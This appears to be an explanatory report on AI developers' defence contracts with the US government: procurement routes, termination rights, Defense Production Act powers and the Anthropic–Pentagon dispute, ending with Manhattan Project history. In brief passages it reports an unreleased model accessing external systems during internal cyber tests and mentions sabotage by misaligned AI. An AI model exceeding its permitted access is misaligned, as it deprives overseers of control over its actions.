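# AI developers under government and defence contracts: what they owe when safety conflicts arise

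## How governments buy AI and where safety commitments fit

Governments and their armed forces buy artificial intelligence from private companies, and in the United States a few developers of large general-purpose models have become defence suppliers. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense brought in four of them, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, to work on national security tasks (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). (The department has used the name Department of War since September 2025; "the Pentagon" means the same body.) These companies have also told the public, their staff and their investors that they will limit how customers use their models and when they build or release new ones. These limits are safety commitments, and they may rule out something a government customer wants.

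In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger government systems. The dispute was still in court that October, when a group of former US officials asked a federal appeals court to reconsider its ruling, as Vincent (2026) reported for the news site DefenseScoop.

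Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, wrote in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that suppliers restrict government use all the time. She was responding to the public argument, much of which was about whether a company may restrict an army at all. How far suppliers can restrict use depends on the buying route, the type of contract and the negotiated terms.

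### Where a commitment can sit

A developer can put a limit in its contract with the customer, in the model's training, in the software around the model, or in a policy it publishes.

A limit in the contract binds the government as well as the developer. A usage policy, the developer's own list of permitted and forbidden uses, binds the government only if the contract includes it. Only the parties can enforce these limits, so a person whom an agency spied on in breach of one would ordinarily have no claim under the contract. Changes to a contract normally need both parties' signatures. However, Tillipman (2026) explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that under standard federal contracts the government can order changes and can end the contract for its own convenience, while a supplier that disagrees must usually keep working and seek money later.

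Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. A trained refusal takes effect when someone uses the model, but no outsider has a right to it unless a contract or law creates one. The developer can remove it through further training, and a large customer can ask for that. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found in records from a freedom of information lawsuit that the Pentagon had sought a model with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. Both sides say that the document was a draft and that the final contract contains no such wording. OpenAI adds that it rejected the wording and the Pentagon agreed to remove it. The document's status is unclear because the lawsuit was for executed contracts only, and a government lawyer first confirmed that the text was final, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. The records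 establish that the Pentagon asked for the wording, but not that OpenAI agreed to it.

Buyers can also set requirements for a model's behaviour. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract templates to carry out a 2025 order by President Trump, which requires language models bought by federal agencies to answer factual questions truthfully and stay politically neutral. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), the templates list the documents vendors must supply as proof.

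The software around the model, or safety stack, consists of filters, monitoring classifiers and other safeguards. (A classifier here is a separate model that scores requests or answers for signs of misuse.) Anthropic (2026) describes four layers in a plan dating from October 2024:

- access controls that fit the safeguards to the customer;
- classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time;
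- slower monitoring that examines the exchanges in more depth;
- a procedure for finding and patching tricks that get past the other layers.

The plan lets Anthropic adjust the safeguards for a partner whose trustworthiness and purpose it has vetted. A government customer could therefore get looser safeguards than the public has.

A developer that still runs its model enforces the safety stack itself and can change it overnight. OpenAI says it kept this control in its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, under terms that keep the model in the cloud and give the company "full discretion" over the stack. The agreement also permits use for all lawful purposes, and Tillipman points out that the published text does not settle which term prevails if a classifier blocks a lawful request. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had already told the department to use models "free from usage policy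 constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

Published policies do not bind customers. The most detailed are frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer sets out the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the safeguards it will apply when a model has them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting an oversight trust. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and roughly once a year an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures. The policy changes often. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and version 3.4 followed on 8 July. Version 3 also dropped Anthropic's commitment to reduce its models' risks to acceptable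 levels whatever its competitors did. The company now says that it cannot by itself follow the recommendations it makes for the whole industry.

Google has a similar arrangement. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an internal "governance function" decides whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable, and the company reviews the framework at least once a year.

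Neither company has capability thresholds, safeguards or governance rules specific to government customers, though some general provisions affect them. Anthropic's officer must review major contracts for consistency with the policy. Anthropic also anticipates in the policy that the risk of sabotage by misaligned AI (systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend) may one day apply to systems inside government. It may redact parts of its public risk reports to comply with national security restrictions or contracts, so a defence deal can reduce what the public learns. Google treats small private deployments as possibly much less risky than public ones. That reasoning could favour a closed military network, although its users may attempt far more dangerous things than the public does.

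OpenAI's policies are changing. In May 2026, it published a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to show how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice, so regulators have a reason to care what the framework says. The older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, and OpenAI began preparing a new version in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

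Such frameworks deal with catastrophic risks. Anthropic handles other concerns mostly through its usage policy, so its framework alone would not have settled the dispute over surveillance.

### The buying routes

The terms that reach the customer depend on how the customer buys. The main US rulebook for federal purchasing is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Tillipman's Washington Technology article covers five common purchasing routes, and her later essay discusses a sixth, the subcontract.

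| Route | How it works | Whose terms are the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase (FAR Part 12) | The agency buys what the developer already sells on the open market | The developer's standard terms, including its usage policy |
| Add-on to an existing licence | The agency takes up an AI feature, such as Microsoft Copilot, under a software agreement it already has | The software vendor's base agreement |
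| General Services Administration (GSA) schedule | The agency orders under a master agreement that the government's central purchasing body has negotiated | The master agreement, which the ordering agency can barely alter |
| Negotiated procurement (FAR Part 15) | The agency bargains over tailored terms, slowly and at some cost | The agency's stated requirements, open to negotiation |
| Other transaction agreement | The parties make a research or prototype deal outside the FAR | Neither side's: the parties write the terms themselves |
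| Subcontract under a prime contractor | Another firm contracts with the government and builds the developer's model into its product | The prime contractor's deal with the government, plus a separate commercial agreement between the two firms |

Governments most commonly buy AI through commercial purchases. The US Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) limits what an agency may demand beyond customary market terms, and the supplier need not grant the government wider rights than other customers get. An agency can ask for more, but often has to pay for it. Under the theory described in a post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, the government is another customer, though a large one. This arrangement makes it hard for the agency to compel the developer to disclose how it trained the model. In the government's recent rewrite of the regulation, *FAR Overhaul*, the part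 on commercial purchases takes precedence over other parts where they conflict.

Suppliers have long restricted how the government uses ordinary software. Under a long-standing FAR rule, agencies take a commercial program under the licence that the supplier customarily gives the public, so long as the licence is consistent with federal law and meets the agency's needs. Such a licence may cap the number of users or forbid copying, and courts will enforce it. In *Bitmanagement Software v. United States* (2021), a federal appeals court held the Navy liable for copyright infringement because it had copied a 3D graphics program across its network without using the tracking tool on which the supplier's permission depended. But a cap on users mainly protects the supplier's income, while a ban on surveillance limits what the state may do with a product it has paid for, which was the Pentagon's complaint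 against Anthropic. Software licences therefore show that a supplier may lawfully restrict the government, but not whether the government should accept a restriction on its missions.

The four agreements of July 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million, were other transaction agreements. This flexible form lets an agency negotiate broad rights and a developer write in its limits. It also allows a much closer relationship than a software sale. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), all four developers agreed to give the Pentagon feedback on its AI strategy and to take part in exercises that forecast the risks of future models.

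A developer working as a subcontractor may have little say over the terms that govern soldiers' use of its model. Claude, for example, reached classified networks through the Maven Smart System, a product of the software company Palantir. In such cases the relevant rights may be spread across two or more contracts, and the developer's own agreement with the government may not determine how soldiers use the model.

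A contractor that builds on another company's AI may have to answer for that company's compliance. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs through a GSA schedule. An early draft of a standard AI clause, since revised, would have required the company to certify that its AI provider met all the government's terms, even though its only agreement with that provider was a click-through form it could not negotiate.

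### Contracts as a substitute for law

Tillipman objects to settling military AI policy through such deals at all, a practice she calls "regulation by contract". A contract binds only its signatories, who can amend it in private, whereas a statute follows public debate and lasts until the legislature changes it. When the contract's limits refer to existing law, the government acts first on its own reading of that law, and the supplier's remedy may come months or years later. Ending the contract does not undo past uses. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to decide the questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

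She also argues that fast commercial purchases tend to leave agencies without adequate audit rights, data protections or safeguards against dependence on one vendor. In her view, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy made this worse. In *Governance as a “Blocker”*, she objects that the strategy treats testing and security approvals as obstacles for a new Barrier Removal Board to waive, while the staff who could exercise judgement over such waivers are leaving.

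Goussac and Boulanin (2026), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, see more promise in procurement. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, they treat it as a way for a state to carry out commitments it has already made. Officials can turn a principle such as reliability into a testable requirement before they invite bids, then specify in the contract what the supplier must prove.

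The two positions are closer than they look. Goussac and Boulanin assume that public commitments already exist and that contracts implement them, while Tillipman objects that Washington has left those commitments to be set in the contracts. There is little evidence so far for Goussac and Boulanin's more hopeful view, and they found it difficult to establish how states apply their responsible AI commitments within their faster buying procedures. The October 2026 templates do show that the Pentagon can use its contracts to implement a policy when it wants to, though that policy concerned truthfulness and political neutrality.

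### What the parties fall out over

In some disputes, the product works but the developer thinks the use is wrong. Anthropic's stand on mass surveillance is an example. A written prohibition suits this kind of conflict fairly well because the parties can name the use in advance. They may still disagree about whether it covers a particular mission, and then what matters most is whose interpretation applies during the mission.

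In other cases, the developer accepts the purpose but doubts that the product can serve it. An engineer who knows that a model often misidentifies vehicles has reason to object to its use in targeting, even if every planned strike is lawful. Testing requirements and a duty to warn suit this problem better than a permanent ban, because reliability changes with each version and the supplier often knows most about the defect. The risk forecasts in the 2025 agreements give developers one channel for such warnings. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies reporting on their own products have a conflict of interest, and argued for independent assessment instead.

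A developer may also conclude that it should not release a model, or keep one running, for any customer. eWeek reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error) in August 2026, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber tests. Such a pause can conflict with a government contract. In the 2025 agreements, the developers promised the Pentagon access to their best models, so a developer that held back its newest one could face a claim that it had failed to deliver. The outcome would depend on delivery terms that the government has partly redacted.

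Anthropic's framework commits the company to delay deployment if it has a highly capable model, is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Customers don't sign that framework, so Anthropic would need a contractual right to withhold or suspend the model to hold a government customer to the delay.

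## When a contractor may stop work, and when the state can compel it

A developer usually has no right to withdraw a model from a US government customer, and it may owe damages if it ends the contract early. In some circumstances, the president can also order a company to take on defence work under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute.

President Trump ordered a rewrite of the FAR in April 2025, and some of the rules have since moved. *Decoding the FAR Overhaul*, a guide by the law firm Wiley, treats formal rulemaking as a later step. In the meantime, agencies apply the new text through deviations, which are official permissions to depart from the codified regulation. The Department of Defense used one to adopt the rewritten Part 12, which covers commercial purchases. *Part 12* (2025), a comparison of the old and new versions by the law firm Schwabe, shows that the rewrite has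 a new structure, so an old section number may no longer lead to the same rule. The main terms of a commercial contract are still in clause FAR 52.212-4, and the version in the signed contract binds the parties.

### How federal contracts end

The government's broadest power is termination for convenience, which requires no fault by the supplier. The supplier has no equivalent right. The codified rule for commercial purchases, *12.403 Termination* (2026), allows the government to end a contract for convenience or for cause. After a termination for convenience, the supplier receives the share of the price that matches the work it has done, plus reasonable charges resulting from the termination, but no profit on the unfinished work. Courts will overturn such a termination only for bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion, which suppliers rarely prove.

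Traditional contracts follow the longer procedures in Part 49 of the FAR. These also cover a prime contractor's duties after the government gives notice, as the contents list in Schwabe's *Part 49* (2025) shows. The prime contractor must normally stop work and end the related subcontracts, so an AI developer working as a subcontractor can lose its subcontract without doing anything wrong.

The government may terminate a contract for default (called termination for cause in commercial contracts) when the supplier fails to deliver, breaks a term, or does not give "adequate assurances" of future performance when asked. If a developer publicly announces that it may withdraw its model, the government could therefore demand assurances before the developer has withdrawn anything.

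Except when delivery is late, the contracting officer (the official with authority to bind the agency) must send a cure notice, which gives the supplier a chance to fix the problem, before terminating the contract. If the officer then terminates, the government owes nothing for services it has not accepted. The government's preferred remedy is to buy a similar service elsewhere and charge the original supplier for the extra cost and the administrative cost of switching. The government must act reasonably and choose a comparable replacement, so it cannot charge the supplier for a much better product. The officer also records the termination in a database that other agencies consult before they award contracts.

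A supplier can challenge the decision by appealing to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or suing in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months. If the government fails to justify terminating for default, the law treats the termination as one for convenience, and the supplier gets paid on that basis.

SamSearch's *FAR 52.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2026) lists excusable delay among the subjects of the commercial clause. A supplier's failure to perform is excused when it results from events beyond the supplier's reasonable control and without its fault or negligence, such as floods and epidemics. A dangerous flaw in the developer's own model will probably not qualify, even if no test available at the time would have found it, because the developer built the model and chose to sell it.

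Under the duty to proceed, the supplier must continue "diligently" with the work until the parties or a court finally resolve any dispute arising under the contract, which can take years. A dispute "arises under" the contract if one of the contract's clauses can settle it, as with a claim for more money after a change. A claim that the government has broken the contract traditionally only "relates to" it, so the ordinary duty may not cover such a claim. Agencies can use a wider version of the disputes clause that covers both kinds. A developer that has signed the wider version, and believes that an agency is breaching an agreed ban on surveillance, must keep the model running while the dispute is resolved.

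Changes to a commercial contract, unlike changes to a traditional government contract, need the written agreement of both sides, so the government cannot unilaterally remove a usage limit it has signed. It has to negotiate, or end the contract and buy from someone else.

Contractors selling through the GSA schedule have even less freedom to stop work. Software companies' standard terms commonly let them suspend a customer that misuses the product. The GSA's standard language for such agreements overrides those terms and bars a licensor from unilaterally revoking, terminating or suspending the government's rights unless the federal contract itself allows it. A licensor that thinks an agency is in breach must bring a claim and keep performing the contract. A usage policy can therefore become part of a schedule contract while the developer loses its usual means of enforcing it, cutting the customer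 off.

### Lawful ways out

A supplier may stop work if the government commits a material breach, meaning one serious enough to defeat much of the purpose of the contract. In *Northern Helex v. United States* (1972), the Court of Claims held that the government's prolonged failure to pay for helium entitled the supplier to stop delivering it. But the supplier has to judge how serious the breach is before any court has ruled, and if it stops work and is wrong, it is itself in default. It may also lose the right to stop if it carries on for too long after the breach.

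It is unclear whether misuse of a model would count as a material breach. That would depend largely on how central the usage limit was to the deal, so a developer can strengthen its case by having the contract describe the limit as essential. The developer would also need to establish that the misuse happened, which is hard on a classified network its staff cannot see.

A contractor may also stop work on the ground of illegality, because a court will not enforce a term that requires a company to commit a crime. This excuse is strongest when the developer's own conduct would be unlawful. It is weaker when the developer supplies a general tool and suspects that an agency is using it unlawfully, since the government will usually have its own legal opinion. Illegality does not cover uses that are lawful but dangerous.

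A developer can also wait for the contract to expire. Many federal contracts run for a base year followed by option years that the government may exercise. If the agency exercises an option properly, the developer must perform for another year at the agreed price, but if the agency lets it lapse, the developer has no duty to continue. A common clause in service contracts also allows the agency to extend the work by up to six months. Declining to bid for the next contract is always lawful, but it doesn't address a fault found during the current one.

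A developer's most reliable way to leave a contract is to use a right to withdraw that it negotiated at the start. Other transaction agreements suit this best because they have no default terms. Some model agreements from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, have let either side withdraw after consultation if the project will not produce results worth its cost. The duty to proceed applies to an other transaction agreement only if the parties include it.

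The events that allow a developer to stop work matter as much as the right to stop. OpenAI has said it could end its Pentagon agreement if the government broke the terms, according to Washington Technology, but a right like that would not help a developer whose own model turned out to be unsafe. That developer's contract would have to let it suspend the service on finding a specified kind of hazard. The contract would also need to settle how much notice the customer gets, whether an older version of the model stays available, and who pays for the interruption in service.

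British defence contracts are similar. The Ministry of Defence's standard conditions, known as DEFCONs, let it terminate for convenience, under DEFCON 656A for contracts below £5 million and DEFCON 656B for larger ones. Suppliers have no equivalent right. DEFCON 514 deals with material breach by the supplier. Under English law, a supplier may end the contract if the customer's breach deprives it of substantially the whole benefit, but a supplier that wrongly judges the breach to be that serious and leaves is itself liable. Outside construction, suppliers have no general right to suspend work because a customer has not paid. A British developer, like an American one, therefore needs to negotiate a right to exit.

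### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a two-year, $200 million contract to supply a model that summarises battlefield sensor reports. Eight months in, its engineers discover that during long sessions the model's summaries sometimes show a second sensor confirming a target when none has. They expect a fix to take most of a year. The developer wants to withdraw the model at once, but the military customer wants to keep using it with a warning to operators.

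If the price accrues evenly, at about $8.3 million a month, the developer has earned $66.7 million, and $133.3 million remains for the other 16 months. The cheapest comparable rival charges $11 million a month, or $176 million for those 16 months.

Under a commercial contract, the developer should first tell the contracting officer about the fault and look for a solution both sides can accept. If the contract describes a service rather than a particular version of the model, an older, safer version might satisfy it. The officer could also agree to end the contract for convenience. The developer would then keep its $66.7 million, recover reasonable winding-up charges and owe nothing.

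If the officer refuses and the developer switches the model off anyway, the government issues a cure notice and then terminates the contract for cause. It buys from the rival and charges the developer $42.7 million, the difference between $176 million and $133.3 million. With $1.3 million in administrative costs, the developer owes $44 million. Each extra $1 million a month in the rival's price adds $16 million. If the rival charged $8 million a month, the developer would owe only the administrative costs.

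If the government pays $20 million at each of ten milestones under an other transaction agreement and has accepted three, the developer has received $60 million for work worth $66.7 million at the even rate. If the developer negotiated a right to withdraw for safety reasons, it owes nothing, though it may lose the $6.7 million of work done since the third milestone. Without that right, the government could claim ordinary damages for breach. The claim would be $36 million, because replacing the remaining work would cost $176 million and the government still had $140 million to pay for it. Including the unpaid work, the developer would lose $42.7 million, the same as before. If $200 million is only a ceiling and the government has ordered less, the claim would be smaller.

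As a subcontractor, the developer has no contract with the government, so the government claims against the prime contractor, which then claims against the developer. Suppose the prime pays the same $42.7 million extra for a substitute model, $25 million to rebuild its product around it, and $40 million to the government for the delay, a total of $107.7 million. A liability cap of 12 months' fees, a common kind of term in commercial software deals, would limit the developer's bill to $100 million. An exclusion of indirect losses could reduce it much further, and a right to suspend an unsafe service could eliminate it.

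| Route | Bill with an agreed way out | Bill after withdrawal in breach |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract | None; the developer also recovers winding-up charges | $44 million |
| Other transaction agreement | None, but perhaps $6.7 million in unpaid work | $36 million, plus the same unpaid work |
| Subcontract | None | $107.7 million, or $100 million with the cap |

Whichever route it takes, the developer also loses the revenue from the remaining months of the contract. These sums would badly hurt a small company, but a large developer might decide to accept the loss.

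A developer that keeps working also faces legal risk, because the duty to proceed does not allow it to conceal a defect. If it kept sending invoices while knowingly hiding the defect, it could face a claim under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its loss. If the government insists on continuing to use the system, the developer's safest course is to describe the defect in writing and keep proof that the government received the warning.

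### Powers under the Defense Production Act

Under contract law, a company that wrongfully stops work usually owes damages. US courts seldom order a company to keep providing a service, so the developer in the example could probably pay its $44 million and leave. However, the government can use the Defense Production Act to require it to continue.

Title I of the Defense Production Act contains the powers of compulsion. The least controversial, according to Rozenshtein (2026) in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, is priority, which lets the president require a company to perform defence contracts ahead of all its other work. An AI developer would have to serve the military first when computing capacity is short, with the same product that other customers get. The government regularly uses this power, including for software.

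Title I also allows the president to make a company accept a contract it does not want, and to allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary for national defence. The government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers during the Korean War, and to redirect medical supplies and vaccines during the coronavirus pandemic. Otherwise it has barely used allocation since Korea, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whose work Rozenshtein draws on. Courts have therefore had few chances to decide how far the power goes.

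The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes two formal findings as conditions for using Title I: that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. But the statute requires these findings only before the president controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, so an order for one company's model might not need them.

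The Commerce Department's regulations set the procedure for using the priority power. An official places a "rated" order, which carries one of two priority levels, DO or the more urgent DX. The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It must normally accept, and it may not charge more or impose different terms than it would for a comparable ordinary order. If it cannot deliver by the date requested, it has to reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet.

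Under 15 C.F.R. 700.13, a supplier may also turn down a rated order on the following grounds, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise:

- the buyer cannot or will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale or payment;
- the order is for an item that the supplier does not supply or a service that it does not perform;
- the supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years;
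- the buyer is someone other than the US government and makes the item or performs the service itself;
- accepting or filling the order would violate another Commerce Department rule or order under the Act.

A developer with safety concerns could sometimes use the listed grounds, although safety and conscience are not among them. If it had kept a new model in-house because of the risks, it could argue that the model was for its own use. If it had withdrawn a faulty model from every customer, it could argue that it no longer supplied the item. Neither argument would work if the developer had withdrawn the model from the military but still sold it to banks.

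The developer in the worked example should also check whether its contract already carries a rating, because the Pentagon rates many of its orders from the start. Abandoning a rated order could be a crime as well as a breach of contract. A person who wilfully violates Title I faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large company, but its executives would have to take the threat of prison seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and defying that order would bring penalties for contempt.

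In return, the Act protects companies from liability for damages resulting from compliance with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. That protection would matter to a developer that kept supplying a model under protest.

### Using the Act on an AI developer

In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. McCarter & English's *Can the Pentagon force an AI company to loosen its guardrails?* reports that Franklin Turner, a procurement lawyer at the firm, told Reuters the scenario was unprecedented and predicted a wave of litigation if the administration acted. Rozenshtein argues that the legal answer depends on what the government demands. It could demand Claude without the contractual limits on its use, or demand that Anthropic retrain the model so that it no longer refuses.

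Both demands raise the unsettled question of whether the statute lets the government compel a company to provide something it does not currently make. Baker reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security think it does. He disagrees, arguing that Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly and did not. The rule that lets companies reject orders for items they do not supply gives his reading some support. But the Commerce Department can direct otherwise, so the rule is weak evidence that Congress withheld the power.

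Rozenshtein also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before the executive claims a power of vast economic or political importance. The government answers that Congress wrote this Act to let presidents direct private industry. That argument is strong when an order demands priority access to an existing product, and it weakens the further an order departs from that.

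The dispute over the demand to drop contractual limits is about whether Claude without them is a different product. The government would say it is the same model, with the same weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), sold on different terms. It could then rely on the allocation power, which lets the president attach conditions. Anthropic would say that the limits are part of the service and that it sells no version without them, so the government is asking for a new product.

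The default regulations help Anthropic whether the limits are terms of sale or part of the product. In the first case, the company can refuse a buyer that will not meet its regularly established terms, and in the second, it can refuse to supply something it does not sell. To override both grounds, the government would need a direction from the Commerce Department or an order under the allocation power. Anthropic would have to show that its terms are in fact regularly established. Its practice of adjusting safeguards for vetted partners could count against it, while the Pentagon's original acceptance of the two disputed limits would count in its favour.

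Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the Act applies to AI, thinks that neither side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favours the government. That seems right as a reading of the text, though a court might hesitate to decide a dispute of this kind on the basis of a power with so little modern history.

Forced retraining would be harder to justify, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Officials could argue that retraining is a service under the Act, which defines services to include the development of a critical technology item. But that definition doesn't settle whether the president can make an unwilling company develop something to the government's design.

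Rozenshtein compares this demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help unlock iPhones. The government relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders in support of their existing powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that the government wanted authority that Congress had chosen not to give. The comparison is imperfect because the Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel, so the government would have a stronger legal basis than the FBI did. The New York case also did not involve an order to write new software, since the phone ran an older operating system that Apple could already get into. A California magistrate ordered Apple to write such software, but the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case before an appeal court could rule.

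Forced retraining also raises a free speech question. If a developer's training decisions are editorial choices, an order to remove the model's refusals could compel the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. A court could avoid the issue by deciding that the statute does not authorise forced retraining.

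Rozenshtein does not separately address the safety stack, which falls between the two demands. Turning off a classifier changes the service the customer receives but not the model's weights. The government's case would be stronger if the developer already ran the model without that classifier for someone else, and weaker if engineers had to build a new deployment.

The one modern precedent for applying the Act to AI is an order by President Biden, which used Title VII, the part covering information gathering, to require developers to report on their training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of adversarial tests. The Trump administration has since rescinded the order. The precedent makes it harder for a developer to argue that AI lies outside the Act altogether, but a duty to report is far less demanding than a duty to supply.

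A developer that received an order would probably comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. The government might not need to win in court, since a company deciding whether to give way has to consider months of uncertainty, and Baker observes that the availability of a power can be enough leverage to get a result by consultation. The government's case would be harder to make if it also called the company a supply chain risk, because it would be arguing that the same technology was both dangerous and indispensable.

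### Whether the Act is still in force

The Act expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, one from October 1990 to August 1991 and the other in October and November 2025. It was due to expire again on 30 September 2026.

Congress renewed it for ten weeks. Section 2004 of the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, replaces the September expiry date with 11 December 2026 and leaves the president's powers unchanged (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed the measure by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and it became law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). In early December the Title I powers were still in force, but they would expire within days unless Congress acted again.

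The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four sections of the Act that would survive a lapse because they have no expiry date, including the one that protects companies from liability when they comply with orders. The power to issue new priority and allocation orders is not among them.

A House bill could make the Defense Production Act harder to use in a dispute like Anthropic's. The DPA Modernization Act would extend the expiring powers to 30 September 2031 but confine Title I to national emergencies declared by the president, natural disasters declared under federal disaster law, and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no companion bill by mid-August. Representative Warren Davidson's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed attaching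 it to the annual defence bill.

Under current law, the president needs only to judge that an order is necessary or appropriate for national defence. The bill would require a declared emergency that the order addresses, so a disagreement over contract terms would not be enough on its own. Presidents declare national emergencies fairly freely, so an AI developer could still face an order. But the developer could challenge in court whether the order really addressed the emergency, which is a more definite ground than current law provides.

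## The Manhattan Project: leaving, objecting and staying

Most of the scientists who built the atomic bomb joined without the kind of legal compulsion that the Defense Production Act allows. Many joined the Manhattan Project, the US Army's secret wartime programme, because they feared that Germany would build the weapon first. That reason disappeared between late 1944 and Germany's surrender in May 1945. One physicist left as a result, others tried to stop the army from using the bomb on Japan without warning, and most carried on working.

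### What the scientists gave up

In 1939 refugee scientists asked their American colleagues to stop publishing research on uranium fission, and, as Gizmodo recounts, the Americans at first refused. Scientists who joined the project no longer had that choice, because every worker, from physicists to builders, signed a pledge of silence, according to the Nuclear Museum in New Mexico. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, a memoir of his years as a chemist at the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, Gest recalls that his eleven papers on radioactive isotopes were published only after the government declassified the work.

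The scientists also gave up free contact with one another. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, favoured compartmentalisation, which meant that each worker knew only what the job required. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In *Oppenheimer's Invitation to Fermi* (1943), he proposed a three-week conference there, partly because information had been "so highly compartmentalized". Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that Oppenheimer's later rules for the laboratory were a compromise between Groves's system and the open exchange that most of the scientists wanted.

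Contact with the outside world was even more restricted. From December 1943 the army censored personal mail at Los Alamos and listened to some long-distance calls, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office. In *Roosevelt's letter to Groves*, the president acknowledged the "very special restrictions" on the scientists and sent them his thanks.

The scientists bargained successfully on one point, the army's plan to staff Los Alamos with commissioned officers. Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, physicists whom Oppenheimer wanted to recruit, thought a military environment was bad for research, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Groves and James Conant, a scientific adviser to Roosevelt, therefore promised in the *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (1943) that the staff would remain civilian until at least January 1944. Bacher accepted the job and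 at the same time submitted a resignation that would take effect if the army militarised the laboratory, which it never did.

Bacher had, in effect, negotiated a way to leave before he started, but the agreement covered only working conditions. *“Military laboratory” evolves into academic outpost*, a history of Los Alamos, describes how final authority over the laboratory rested with a Military Policy Committee of three officers and two science administrators. The staff had no vote on how the government would use the bomb.

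### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, came to Los Alamos with the British team. He told his story in a 1985 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and the Nuclear Museum reproduces a long extract as *Rotblat Account*.

Rotblat had scruples about the work from the start. The fall of Poland overcame them, according to Secular Solstice's *Joseph Rotblat on the Development of Nuclear Weapons*, an adaptation of the article. He persuaded himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one, and he never imagined that they would use theirs, even against Germany. In a passage quoted in Miller's *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005), he later called this reasoning folly, because Hitler would probably have destroyed London from his bunker whatever the retaliation.

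In March 1944 Groves came to dinner at the house of James Chadwick, the senior British physicist, where Rotblat was living. Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat did not claim to remember the exact words, but he was sure of their meaning. The remark shocked him because Soviet soldiers were dying in their thousands to hold down the German army. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also told Rotblat that he feared an arms race between East and West. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and Rotblat asked to go home.

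When Chadwick relayed the request, the head of intelligence at Los Alamos showed him a thick dossier on Rotblat. It contained allegations that Rotblat planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. The only true part was that Rotblat had been meeting a woman in Santa Fe. Chadwick had approved the visits, but they broke a security rule. In an unpublished article quoted in The Independent's *Sir Joseph Rotblat*, Rotblat wrote that he and the woman had talked about literature, the war and his plans to return to Poland, but never about the bomb.

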